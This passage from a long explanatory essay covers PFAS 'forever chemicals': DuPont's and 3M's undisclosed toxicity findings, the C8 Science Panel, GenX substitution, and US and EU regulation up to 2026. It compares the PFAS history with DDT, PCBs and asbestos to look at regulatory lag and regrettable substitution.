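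In 2019, Ian Cousins of Stockholm University and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that high persistence is by itself a reason for concern. If industry keeps releasing a substance that hardly breaks down, its concentration keeps rising and may eventually reach a harmful level, including for harms that nobody has thought to test for. By the time researchers find the harm, nobody can remove the substance quickly. Regulators who wait for proof of toxicity may therefore get it too late to prevent much of the harm.

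The formula treats the environment as a single tank, so its outlook for people is too pessimistic. Rivers carry PFOS to the sea, and people stop taking it in when it leaves their food and household goods. Average PFOS levels in American blood fell by more than 80 percent in the two decades after 3M stopped making it, though hardly any of the PFOS had broken down.

Manufacturers object that persistence does no harm if a substance can't get into living things. PTFE molecules are too large to pass through a cell membrane and don't dissolve in water, and surgeons use PTFE for artificial blood vessels. A 2018 review concluded that PTFE and similar plastics, called fluoropolymers, meet the usual criteria for polymers of low concern. Several employees of fluoropolymer companies co-wrote it. Rainer Lohmann, Cousins and others replied in 2020 that factories release smaller, mobile PFAS when they make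 these plastics, and that burning or dumping the plastics may release more.

The manufacturers have a good case that the finished plastic is safe at ordinary temperatures, but it can be dangerous when overheated. In a 1973 test that Gaber and colleagues describe, a Teflon-coated pan killed quail and parakeets when it reached 280°C. The case for the industry as a whole is much weaker, because the worst PFOA contamination on record came from a factory that made Teflon.

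### What the companies knew and what the public knew

Outsiders can read some of DuPont's internal reports because the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained them in court. He represented the Tennants, a West Virginia farming family whose cattle had become sick near a DuPont landfill. Their suit, settled in 2001, established that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA. The chemical had seeped into the ground and reached the Ohio River and local water supplies. Gaber and colleagues read all 39 documents in an archive of papers from Bilott's cases, dated 1961 to 2006, and compared them with the published research.

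Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology, wrote the 1961 report. She found that chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 it reported that two dogs had died two days after a single dose of 450 milligrams.

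DuPont also had evidence from its workers. In 1978 its physician reported that raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, were nearly four times as common in employees who worked near Teflon as in others. The company had two laboratories re-evaluate the tests. Both found the same trend, but they defined "normal" differently. DuPont used the looser definition and reported no conclusive evidence that the work had caused a health problem.

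A 1980 survey of pregnancies among DuPont's workers found eye defects in two of eight babies. 3M had already seen eye changes in the young of exposed rats. DuPont took the risk seriously enough to move women away from C8, also called PFOA, but it did not publish the survey or tell employees about the two babies. It told staff that it knew of no birth defects at the plant caused by the chemical. Eight births are too few to establish a cause, and independent scientists who later studied the surrounding population found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects.

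The companies also learned that PFOA stays in people far longer than in rats. A 1981 study found a half-life of seven to nine days in male rats, and in 1994 DuPont put the half-life in human blood at 1.5 to 3 years. The stock formula also applies to bodies, so if a person and a male rat take in the same daily dose for their weight, the person ends up with roughly a hundred times as much PFOA per kilogram. A dose that looked safe in rats could therefore be unsafe for people.

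In 1968 Donald Taves, a toxicologist at the University of Rochester, reported in *Nature* that some of the fluorine in human blood was in a form that ordinary fluoride tests missed. He could detect it only after burning the sample to ash. In 1976 he and two colleagues suggested that the compound resembled PFOA and might come from consumer products. They could not trace it much further because the gas chromatographs that had revealed DDT and PCBs work on substances that evaporate, and PFOS and PFOA exist in blood as salts, which hardly evaporate. According to the medical review *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, 3M's researchers had found both compounds in fish in the 1970s, but the public learned of this much later.

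3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS. A DuPont lawyer wrote in an email that 3M was stopping because the chemical was "too persistent in the environment and gets into our blood". The following year, 33 years after Taves's paper, John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan of Michigan State University reported PFOS in wildlife from around the world, including polar bears and albatrosses.

Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies knew PFAS were toxic forty years before the public health community did. That figure overstates the gap because it compares a 1970 rating based on animals with 2011 findings about human disease. In the 1980s, about twenty years after Hood's report, scientists published animal studies that showed liver damage. 3M's medical director had also published measurements of fluorine compounds in workers' blood in 1980, though he saw no ill effects. The 39 documents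 come from one lawyer's cases, mostly against one company.

There is good evidence for the narrower charge that DuPont repeatedly found signs of harm and neither published them nor reported them to the EPA. Somebody also wanted one memo from 1994 destroyed. The EPA took action in 2004, and DuPont settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects. The penalty was a record at the time, but the total was less than 2 percent of DuPont's annual revenue from PFOA. The companies mostly kept quiet, and Gaber and colleagues found little sign in the archive of payments for favourable research, a tactic associated with the tobacco industry.

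### The C8 Science Panel

The strongest evidence about people came from the unusual settlement of a second lawsuit, *Leach v. DuPont*, which residents brought because PFOA had contaminated their drinking water. The two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel, and DuPont paid for their research. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" with PFOA, meaning that a connection among the residents was more likely than not. If the panel found a link, DuPont could not later deny in court that PFOA can cause the disease, and if it found none, the residents gave up their right to sue over that disease.

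About 69,000 people answered questionnaires and gave blood in 2005 and 2006, for up to $400 each. The researchers also estimated each person's past exposure from the factory's emissions, the movement of PFOA through air and groundwater, and where the person had lived. These estimates helped in interpreting the blood tests, because kidneys remove PFOA from the blood. Failing kidneys can therefore raise a person's PFOA level, and a blood test alone could make PFOA look like the cause of the kidney disease.

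The panel looked at more than 50 diseases and reported in 2011 and 2012. It found probable links with six:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- thyroid disease
- ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel
- high blood pressure in pregnancy
- high cholesterol

It found none for most of the others, including diabetes and stroke.

The legal standard "more likely than not" allows for a good deal of doubt. In a 2013 study of these residents by Vaughn Barry and colleagues, the risk of testicular cancer rose by 34 percent with each roughly 2.7-fold increase in estimated exposure. The confidence interval ran from no increase to 79 percent, and the estimate was based on fewer than 20 cases. The findings still led to compensation claims from more than 3,500 people, which DuPont and its spin-off Chemours settled for $670.7 million in 2017.

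### What remains disputed at low doses

In 2023 IARC classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans, its highest category. It based this on sufficient evidence from animals and strong evidence that PFOA causes changes in exposed people that are typical of carcinogens. Studies of cancer in people provided only limited evidence, for kidney and testicular cancer. IARC classified PFOS as possibly carcinogenic. As with DDT, these ratings reflect how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer, not how many cancers it causes.

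Residents near DuPont's factory typically had about seven times as much PFOA in their blood as the typical American. The main scientific dispute is whether PFAS harm people at the much lower levels most people carry, and regulators have reached very different answers. In 2016 the EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS. In 2022 its interim figure for PFOA was 0.004 parts per trillion, 17,500 times lower.

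The difference came mostly from evidence about immune effects. In 2016 the EPA declined to base its advice on these effects because it lacked human dosing data and confirmation in animals at low doses. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* describes how New Jersey did use the same kind of evidence, noting that it agreed with studies of vaccination in people. By 2022 the EPA was basing its PFOA advice on children's weaker antibody response to vaccines. Studies have linked exposure to weaker responses in several groups of children, but it is less clear that children with somewhat fewer antibodies catch more infections.

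The effect of PFOA on cholesterol is also uncertain. People with more PFOA in their blood tend to have higher cholesterol, but the relation is steepest at low levels and flattens out at high ones, which is odd for a toxic effect. In a small trial that gave cancer patients very large doses of PFOA as a possible treatment, their cholesterol fell. One explanation is that reabsorbing more bile raises both cholesterol and PFOA in the blood. The evidence for harm is good at the levels found near the factory, but at ordinary levels it suggests small effects, which are as hard to confirm as the effect of background PCBs on children's intelligence.

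### From PFOA to GenX

DuPont's 1994 report advised looking for less toxic replacements for PFOA. American manufacturers eliminated PFOA by the end of 2015 under an agreement with the EPA. In making Teflon, DuPont replaced it with GenX, a trade name for a process whose main chemical is HFPO-DA. HFPO-DA has six carbon atoms instead of PFOA's eight, and an oxygen atom in the chain. Company data suggest that it leaves the human body in days, while PFOA takes years.

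GenX improves on PFOA in one respect, since a person who takes in a steady amount accumulates far less of it. But its fluorinated parts still resist breakdown, so they can build up in the environment as PFOA did. It also dissolves easily in water. In 2016 Detlef Knappe of North Carolina State University and colleagues reported an average of 631 parts per trillion of the GenX compound HFPO-DA in the Cape Fear River, at a drinking-water intake downstream of a Chemours factory. Ordinary water treatment did not remove it. The EPA's 2021 assessment set a safe daily dose for GenX lower than its 2016 figure for PFOA, mainly because of liver damage in mice.

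GenX is an example of regrettable substitution, since it belongs to the same chemical family as the compound it replaced. The European Commission acknowledges in *PFAS pollution*, a web guide to its policy, that restricting individual PFAS often leads to hazardous replacements.

### American drinking water

In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in American drinking water. The rule gave water systems until 2029 to bring PFOA and PFOS below 4 parts per trillion each. One gram of PFOA is enough to bring the water in a hundred Olympic swimming pools to that level. The EPA had concluded that no exposure to the two chemicals is free of risk, and it set the limit at about the lowest concentration laboratories can measure reliably.

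Three other PFAS, including GenX and PFNA, had limits of 10 parts per trillion each. The EPA also set a limit for mixtures of these three and a fourth compound, PFBS. Water systems divide each compound's concentration by its reference level, and the results must not add up to more than 1. Water with 6 parts per trillion each of GenX and PFNA would meet both individual limits but exceed the mixture limit, with a sum of 1.2.

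On 18 May 2026 the Trump administration's EPA proposed to keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but withdraw the limits on the other compounds and the mixture rule. Water systems could apply for two more years, until 2031, to meet the remaining limits. Systems with more than 12 parts per trillion of PFOA or PFOS would have to take interim measures during the extension, according to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings Set to Shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026). Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, objected to the procedure behind the limits, saying that his predecessors had "cut corners and failed to follow the law", as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water* reported. The EPA says that a fresh review could lead to stricter limits, but until then federal law would not require water systems to remove GenX from tap water.

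The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's tracker *PFAS in Drinking Water*, last updated on 18 September 2026, still listed both changes as proposals. Three petitions against the 2024 rule were also before a federal appeals court. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* warned that water systems could not tell which limits, if any, they would have to meet in 2029.

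Liability for old pollution has become firmer. In 2024 the EPA classed PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which lets it order polluters to clean up contaminated land. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld this on 18 August 2026. Industry groups did not appeal to the Supreme Court by the deadline, according to National Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay*. The Trump administration has chosen to keep the rule.

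### The European proposal to ban the whole class

The EU was among the first to restrict individual PFAS, but the European Court of Auditors found that each restriction takes five years on average and that companies often switch to another PFAS already on the market. At that pace, regulators restricting twenty compounds at a time would need 350 years to cover the 1,400 in use. The auditors also found that the EU's "no data, no market" principle had remained largely theoretical for PFAS, because the law had not produced enough information to judge the hazards of most of them. A third of member states made no targeted checks between 2020 and 2025 on whether companies obeyed the PFAS restrictions in chemicals law.

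In January 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway asked the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to consider banning the manufacture and sale of all PFAS that do not fully degrade, across all uses. The agency received more than 5,600 comments, and two of its committees examined the proposal (de la Flor Tejero, 2026, *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*). In its opinion of 2 March 2026, the risk committee confirmed the hazards, found existing measures insufficient and called for a further restriction across the EU.

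The socio-economic committee, which weighs costs and alternatives, published a draft the same month and received another 3,511 comments, about 600 of them from Japan. It adopted its final opinion on 19 November, supporting a ban on PFAS as a group, with exemptions for uses where the cost to society of a ban would outweigh the benefit. It thought more exemptions might be needed but lacked the data to name them. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 18 months as the normal transition period.

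Eight sectors, including printing, seals, military equipment and some medical uses, entered the proposal too late for detailed study. The committee recommended temporarily exempting all their uses until they are assessed. This leaves out many uses, but Enes and Mezzasalma of the European Medicines Agency noted that the opinions would still cover more than 90 percent of PFAS emissions. The committee supported requiring exempt users to limit their emissions, but it could not tell whether the benefits would justify the cost.

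The European Commission now has to draft the law within three months of receiving the opinions, and member states will then vote on it. The draft was expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). The Commission has promised to ban PFAS in consumer goods such as clothes and pizza boxes, with exceptions for sectors such as defence and health. Drug companies have warned that they will move production abroad unless they get lasting exemptions. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, wants exemptions to be temporary and only for essential uses that have no substitute.

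The Commission's estimates suggest that acting early would save money, as one would expect with chemicals that hardly break down. It estimates that pollution at current levels would cost Europe €440 billion by 2050 and that cutting releases at source could save €110 billion. Treating the polluted water instead would cost more than €1 trillion.

The auditors published their report the day before the committee's final opinion. They urged the Commission to speed up the decision on the proposed ban by 2027 and to shorten its other procedures for harmful PFAS by 2029. If governments adopt the ban in 2027, the first prohibitions would take effect in late 2028 or 2029, after the normal transition period.

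## What the four cases share and where they differ

For each of these materials, a credible warning appeared within twenty years of the start of mass use. Governments then took decades to restrict the material broadly, and they still have not done so for most PFAS. The restriction dates in the table come from places with well-documented histories, and other places sometimes acted earlier. Sweden, for example, had banned PCBs by 1972.

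| | DDT | PCBs | Asbestos | PFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass use begins | 1945 | 1929 | 1879 | About 1950 |
| First credible warning | 1946: spraying kills birds and fish | 1937: vapours damage rats' livers | 1898: dust harms factory workers | 1961: Teflon chemicals enlarge rats' livers (unpublished) |
| First public evidence of wide spread or harm | 1962: *Silent Spring* | 1966: Jensen identifies PCBs in wildlife | 1930: a quarter of workers examined have asbestosis | 2001: PFOS in wildlife around the world |
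| Broad restriction | 1972, United States | 1979, United States | 1999, Britain | 2006, EU, PFOS only |
| Years from mass use to warning | 1 | 8 | 19 | 11 |
| Years from mass use to public evidence | 17 | 37 | 51 | 51 |
| Years from warning to restriction | 26 | 42 | 101 | 45 |
| Years from public evidence to restriction | 10 | 13 | 69 | 5 |
| Exposure today | Falling | Falling where scientists measure it | Use well below its 2000 level, recent trend unclear | PFOS falling, TFA rising |

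PFAS have no single starting date. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues date large-scale manufacture to the 1940s and widespread use to the 1950s in *The Unintentional Role of Chemical Regulation in Regrettable Substitution*.

Exposure trends also differ among PFAS. In Germany's archive of human and wildlife samples, PFOS peaked in the late 1990s, according to *Pre regulatory actions as a driver for reduced PFAS emissions*. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a very small PFAS that forms when many refrigerant gases and pesticides break down, is still building up. In *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)*, Arp, Gredelj and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 studies and found that concentrations in rain, rivers, drinking water, soil and plants were more than ten times higher after 2010 than before. Different teams took those samples in different places, which could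 account for some of the rise, but TFA also rose by up to 17 times in repeat samples of surface water around Beijing between 2002 and 2012.

### How the lag depends on the warning

The asbestos lag is 101 years if the count starts with Lucy Deane's 1898 report, 44 if it starts with Richard Doll's 1955 study of lung cancer, and 35 if it starts in 1964, when experts were coming to accept that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Deane's report concerned dust and ill health in general. She could hardly have warned about cancers that take decades to appear, because the industry was about twenty years old.

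*Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 study of hazards that regulators were slow to control, dates the first cases of chloracne from PCBs to 1899. That date is too early to be useful, because factories did not start making PCBs until 1929. The patients had probably been exposed to other chlorinated chemicals. Counting from 1899 would give a lag of 80 years, including 30 years before production began.

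PFAS had a public warning as well as DuPont's private one. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (Scheringer, Arp and Cousins, 2026) traces the public warning to Goldman's 1972 work on how enzymes break the bonds between carbon and elements such as fluorine. One enzyme could remove the fluorine from a small molecule containing a single fluorine atom, but trifluoroacetate, the form that TFA takes in water, did not react. Goldman concluded that compounds with carbon-fluorine bonds posed "at least a potential threat to the environment". The EU restricted PFOS 34 years after his warning.

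Dosunmu and colleagues cite earlier histories in which the lag was often 30 to 100 years, but those counts start from the first sign of harm. It seems fairer to start when regulators could have known about the specific harm that justified a restriction. Ratcliffe reported thin eggshells in 1967, five years before the American ban on DDT. Jensen identified PCBs in wildlife 13 years before the American ban on making them, and about six before the Swedish ban. 3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was in people's blood, and the EU restricted the chemical eight years later. Only asbestos has a very long lag by this measure, at 44 years from Doll's study. For the three synthetic materials, most of the delay came before regulators had the decisive evidence.

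This fairer count makes the handling of PFAS look better than it was, because the 2006 restriction covered only PFOS. If the EU's ban on the whole class takes effect in late 2028, it will come 30 years after 3M's notice to the EPA and 67 years after DuPont's toxicologist reported enlarged livers in rats.

### Harms that nobody knew about and harms that some people ignored

The European Environment Agency distinguishes societal ignorance, where nobody knows about a hazard, from institutional ignorance, where somebody knows but the decision-makers do not. Describing the four cases requires a further category for hazards that officials had heard about but did little to control.

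Nobody knew that eggshells were thinning, though anyone could have found out by weighing the shells in a museum's collection. Similarly, the agency points out that early twentieth-century methods were good enough to track the health of asbestos workers, but nobody used them systematically. PCBs are a better example of unavoidable ignorance, since Jensen was working with new instruments.

Companies held much of the missing evidence on PFAS. 3M's scientists had found its compounds in fish in the 1970s, but the company did not go to the EPA about PFOS until 1998. According to Dosunmu and colleagues, it did so partly because of pressure from one of its own ecotoxicologists. In 2006 3M paid $1.5 million to settle claims that it had broken the reporting rules, without admitting that it had. Asbestos manufacturers had likewise kept the 1943 finding of tumours in mice from being published.

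But government employees wrote the first warnings about both DDT and asbestos, and a 1944 US government study found that PCBs damaged animals' livers. Secrecy can't explain why officials did so little about those warnings. The phrase "harm before understanding" therefore describes the public's experience in all four cases, but that of regulators mainly in the case of PFAS. It does not describe the experience of the makers of PFAS and asbestos, who had evidence of harm that they did not publish. It partly describes Monsanto's, since the company knew that PCBs could injure workers but seems to have been surprised by their spread around the world. For DDT, the important warnings were public from the start.

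Better disclosure rules would have helped most with PFAS. They would have helped less with asbestos, because Deane's superiors already had her report. With DDT's thinning of eggshells, there was nothing to disclose, and governments would have needed to pay for long-term monitoring.

### Which common features hold

Accounts of slow harm tend to include the same features. The product is useful, its victims are scattered and its effects are delayed. The makers know more than they say, and critics have to prove the harm. Clean-up is expensive, and the replacement turns out to be harmful too. Of these features, only the product's usefulness and the burden of proof on critics apply to all four materials without much qualification.

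**Usefulness.** The benefits of the same material varied widely between uses. DDT saved lives when sprayed on bedroom walls, but on cotton it mainly saved farmers money. PCBs made hospital transformers safer, but Monsanto also sold them for copy paper. Once a material is in thousands of products, its users resist giving up any of it. Hansen, Bunde and colleagues (2024), in *Late lessons from early warnings on PFAS*, examined why regulators acted late, and Scheringer and colleagues report that this lock-in was one of the four reasons they found. Sometimes redesigning a process removes the need for the chemical. Chrome platers used PFOS to suppress the mist above their baths, but they can control the mist by lowering the air pressure instead.

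By convention, scientists report an effect only if chance would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. This rule guards against false alarms, but it means small studies often miss real harm. Grandjean's *Science for precautionary decision-making* describes how people then call such a study "negative" and take it as evidence of safety. Research on PCBs and children's intelligence is vulnerable to this mistake because the likely effect is small.

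Researchers also tend to study chemicals already known to be dangerous. Grandjean counted 1,968 articles on the main form of DDT in 78 journals from 2000 to 2009, but only 271 on PFOS. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that the EPA had singled out for lack of safety data appeared 352 times in total. Critics of a new material therefore have to meet a high standard of proof with little research to draw on.

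This arrangement is not inevitable. The European Environment Agency cites a 1973 Swedish law that let regulators act on a scientific suspicion of risk and required manufacturers to show beyond reasonable doubt that a substance was safe. The American decision on DDT also required less proof than most, since the EPA cancelled nearly all uses without settled evidence of harm to people.

For much of the history of asbestos, its worst effects fell on workers whom researchers could trace, not on scattered victims. PCBs and PFAS harmed both scattered people and concentrated groups. Much of the evidence came from the concentrated groups, which included families poisoned by PCBs in cooking oil and residents exposed to PFAS near DuPont's factory.

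**Delayed effects.** Asbestos has the longest delay between exposure and disease. DDT affected birds much sooner, thinning their eggshells almost as soon as it went on general sale, but people noticed only later. PCBs and asbestos both made workers visibly ill long before scientists recognised their less obvious effects, and that illness was a useful warning. But a material that makes nobody ill at first may still be dangerous, as the European Environment Agency observes of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

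**Private knowledge.** Companies withheld evidence on asbestos, PCBs and PFAS, though less thoroughly on PCBs. Hidden evidence explains little of the delay over DDT. The companies had a financial motive. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) reports that in virtually all the cases the agency had studied, companies thought it profitable to carry on, mainly because other people bore the costs of the harm. It also notes that some firms stopped using asbestos in the 1970s. These firms bought asbestos, and had less to lose than the firms that mined and processed it.

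**Costly removal.** DDT is again the exception, since residues on the New Jersey marsh fell quickly once spraying stopped. Asbestos is expensive to strip out of buildings, but it mostly stays where builders put it. PCBs will cost billions to destroy. TFA is worse, because the most effective way to remove it from water is to force the water through a very fine membrane, which typically wastes half the water and leaves a concentrate that still has to be destroyed.

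### Regrettable substitution

The replacement for a banned material has to do the same job, and the property that made the old material useful is often what made it harmful. Early substitutes for asbestos were other fibrous minerals, some with fibres of similar size, and these turned out to carry similar risks, though much lower ones. GenX, which replaced PFOA, also resists heat and chemical attack, and this resistance makes it persist in rivers.

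Refrigerants have the longest chain of substitutions. Arp and colleagues trace it from ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which manufacturers replaced with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because CFCs seemed safer. CFCs then turned out to destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Their successors did less damage to ozone or none, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The newest replacements trap far less heat, but some of them turn into TFA in the air. By one estimate, one of these refrigerants produced 6,900 tonnes of TFA in the EU in 2020 and could produce up to 47,650 tonnes a year by 2050.

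Each of these changes reduced the problem that prompted it, so a regrettable substitution can still bring some improvement. Replacing CFCs was plainly worth doing even though it added TFA to the rain.

DDT's substitutes were dangerous in a different way, to farm workers instead of wildlife. PCBs are the weakest example, since returning to mineral oil in transformers mainly brought back a fire risk that engineers already understood.

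Dosunmu and colleagues blame regulators as well as industry for the substitutions among PFAS. The EU restricted these chemicals one at a time, so companies could switch to a close relative, and many moved to PFAS with shorter chains. These build up less in the body, but manufacturers often need more of them, because a chain of eight carbon atoms works best at a surface. Dosunmu and colleagues want regulators to evaluate a substance before giving it a registration number, whereas companies in the EU can currently register a substance before it is evaluated.

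Scheringer and colleagues recommend regulating whole groups of similar chemicals, so that one member can't be swapped for another. A group ban could also remove safe members, but that matters less when users have an unrelated alternative, such as glass fibre in place of insulating foam blown with fluorinated gas.

### A test for threats to the whole planet

In 2009 a group of scientists proposed a set of planetary boundaries, limits on human pressure within which they thought humanity could live safely. They included chemical pollution but did not define its limit. Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, argued that there were many such limits, and set three conditions that a chemical must meet together to pose a threat of this kind. MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are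 Planetary Boundary threats*, stated them as follows:

- The chemical disrupts a vital process of the Earth system in a way that nobody knows about.
- People discover the disruption only when it is already a global problem.
- The disruption is hard to reverse.

CFCs are the model case. Scientists thought they were harmless until 1974, and the chemicals were thinning the ozone layer over a continent before anyone measured the damage on the ground.

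None of the four materials clearly meets the first condition in this form. Thin eggshells and lost IQ points are serious, but they are not failures of a vital Earth process. Scheringer and colleagues define the condition more broadly, to include unknown damage to human health or ecosystems. They need this broader version to treat PFOA as a planetary threat, because their case depends on PFOA causing cancer in people.

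On the broad version, PCBs fit best. Jensen learned what they were and that they were in wildlife at the same time, and they still endanger killer whales more than forty years after the American ban. DDT fits the condition about discovery fairly well, since it was already in the seabirds of the open Pacific when Ratcliffe reported thin eggshells. It fits the condition about reversibility less well, because most of the affected birds recovered within a few decades.

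PFAS meet the conditions only if "discover" means public discovery. DuPont had its rat results in 1961, long before anyone knew that PFOS had reached polar bears. The conditions don't specify who has to know, although the answer makes a large difference for regulators.

Asbestos fails the test because doctors and inspectors found its harm in individual factories. Yet it kills more people than the other three have been shown to kill. The test identifies harms that spread through air, water and food chains but misses those that spread through trade.

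TFA shows how hard the test is to apply in advance. Arp and colleagues argue that it meets the conditions because it is accumulating everywhere, is practically impossible to remove, and could have undiscovered effects. In 2021 a UN panel reported in *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate* that environmental TFA levels were well below those known to be toxic. *The Effects of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA) in Humans* (2025) also describes its acute toxicity at environmental levels as very low.

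Some later evidence is less reassuring. Germany has proposed classifying TFA as a presumed danger to human reproduction, based on tests in rabbits. In 2023 the Netherlands set a drinking-water guideline of 2.2 micrograms per litre, compared with the 60 Germany set in 2020. One survey of German drinking-water sources found an average of 0.9 micrograms per litre and a maximum of 12.4. But the Dutch guideline relies on an estimate of how toxic TFA is relative to PFOA, so any error in that estimate would carry over to the guideline.

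Neither side can settle the matter by testing for known effects, because the condition concerns an unknown one. Almost any persistent chemical might have an undiscovered effect, and nobody can prove that it doesn't. MacLeod and colleagues recognise this difficulty and recommend ranking chemicals by how the environment becomes exposed to them, and watching vital Earth processes for unexpected changes. That gives regulators something they can measure, though it identifies possible threats rather than known ones.

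### The twelve late lessons

The European Environment Agency's 2001 study drew twelve lessons from case histories that included asbestos and PCBs, so those two cases can't test the lessons independently. The agency's second volume, published in 2013, added DDT, and Hansen and colleagues later applied the agency's approach to PFAS. The table summarises each lesson and its support in the four cases.

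| Lesson | Support in the four cases |
|---|---|
| Allow for ignorance as well as known risks | Strong: nobody foresaw thin eggshells or PCBs in eagles |
| Monitor health and the environment over the long term | Strong: hobbyists' egg collections did the job for DDT |
| Look for blind spots in the science | Strong: ordinary tests missed the fluorine compounds in blood |
| Reduce barriers between disciplines | Moderate: doctors who set asbestos standards neglected long-term disease |
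| Check real-world conditions | Strong for PCBs and asbestos, which leaked from equipment and reached unprotected builders |
| Scrutinise claimed benefits as well as risks | Mixed: many uses were trivial, but DDT's benefit against malaria was real |
| Compare alternatives | Strong for DDT, asbestos and PFAS, weaker for PCBs |
| Use local and lay knowledge | Moderate: pigeon racers and a farmer raised alarms, but asbestos workers were also falsely reassured |
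| Consider the values of different groups | Little direct evidence |
| Keep regulators independent of interested parties | Strong for asbestos and PFAS, where companies held key data |
| Reduce obstacles within institutions | Moderate: asbestos rules covered factories but not building sites |
| Act on reasonable grounds for concern | Strong for asbestos and PFAS, and the DDT ban shows that a government can do it |

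DDT and PFAS support most of the lessons, which is some evidence that the lessons hold beyond the agency's original cases. But lessons this general are easy to support. "Look for blind spots" fits almost any failure in hindsight but gives an official little help in finding the blind spot beforehand.

The lessons can also conflict. More research may delay action, and it doesn't always reduce uncertainty. The agency cites the North American Great Lakes, where intensive study raised new questions about what was killing the birds. It advises experts who call for more research to say in advance whether precautions should begin before or after it.

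Its most practical suggestion is to treat persistence and accumulation in living things as warning signs, even before anyone has found harm. Regulators could have applied the persistence criterion to all four materials early on, because manufacturers and users valued each of them for its durability.

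## How typical the four cases are

A regulator who treated persistence as a warning sign would also have examined window glass, bricks and stainless steel, which last for decades and have done little harm. The four cases can't show how reliable the warning sign is, because people remember them for the harm they caused.

The four cases were chosen because they did harm, which statisticians call selecting on the outcome. Suppose industry has brought 100,000 chemicals to market. A historian who picks the four most notorious failures will write much the same chapters whether five of those chemicals do slow harm around the globe or 5,000 do, so a reader can't learn from the chapters how common such harm is.

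### Counting the chemicals

*Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution* (2020), by Zhanyun Wang and colleagues, combined 22 official inventories from 19 countries and regions and found more than 350,000 registered chemicals and mixtures, up to three times earlier estimates. Companies had kept the identities of more than 50,000 confidential, and the inventories described up to 70,000 others ambiguously. Outsiders may therefore be unable to identify as many as a third of the entries.

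Some registered chemicals are not in use. *Toward Product Safety and Circularity* cites a UN estimate that 40,000 to 60,000 industrial chemicals are in commerce.

For the numerator, the closest thing to an official count of slow global harms is the Stockholm Convention's list, which had 37 entries in January 2026 (Ohno Woodall, 2026, *Ongoing GMP efforts of the Stockholm Convention Secretariat*). The list began with twelve entries, and governments have since added about one a year, including four groups of PFAS.

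Other researchers have counted chemicals whose predicted properties resemble those of these pollutants. Their software predicts from a molecule's structure how fast it breaks down and how strongly it builds up in fish. In 2010 Philip Howard and Derek Muir screened 22,263 substances from American and Canadian lists and picked out 610 that were probably persistent and accumulating. According to EPA slides on the project, they aimed to find chemicals that nobody had yet measured in the environment. *Screening for PBT chemicals among the “existing” and “new” chemicals* (2012), by Strempel and colleagues, added predicted toxicity and compared about 95,000 chemicals with the thresholds in EU law.

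| Count | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty entries among registered chemicals | 37 | 350,000 | 0.01% |
| Treaty entries among chemicals in commerce | 37 | 40,000 to 60,000 | 0.06% to 0.09% |
| Potentially persistent and accumulating (Howard and Muir) | 610 | 22,263 | 2.7% |
| Potentially persistent, accumulating and toxic (Strempel and colleagues) | About 2,850 | 95,000 | About 3% |
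| The same, among the EU's "new" chemicals | About 140 | 2,781 | About 5% |

Governments have agreed to control 37 chemicals worldwide because they persist, travel and do harm. That is roughly one chemical in 10,000, or nearer one in 1,000 of those in commerce, though some of the 37 are old pesticides that hardly anyone still sells. About one chemical in 35 has a structure that suggests it might belong with them. So DDT and PCBs are unusual among chemicals, but even a low rate among tens of thousands of products has produced dozens of pollutants serious enough for a global treaty.

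The last row, which covers the EU's "new" chemicals, is a little discouraging. Companies first notified these chemicals after 1981, well after *Silent Spring* and the discovery of PCBs in wildlife, yet their share of suspects is no lower than in the larger set. The difference between 3 and 5 percent may only reflect different mixes of products, but it doesn't suggest that industry had learned to avoid the pattern.

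### Why the treaty's share is a minimum

The treaty's list leaves out asbestos, as well as CFCs, which come under a separate treaty on the ozone layer. One entry can cover a whole family of chemicals. All 209 forms of PCB share an entry, and one now under discussion, for dioxins and furans containing bromine, could cover up to 4,200 chemicals.

To be listed, a substance also has to get through a political process. Blepp, Groß and colleagues (2012) noted in *Development of a List of Potential POP Candidates for the Stockholm Convention* that no government is obliged to propose one. When the treaty's expert committee discussed the brominated compounds in autumn 2025, many members wanted to move them to the next stage because they are similar to dioxins already on the list. Members from China, India and the Maldives thought the evidence was insufficient, so the committee put off its decision,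 according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025).

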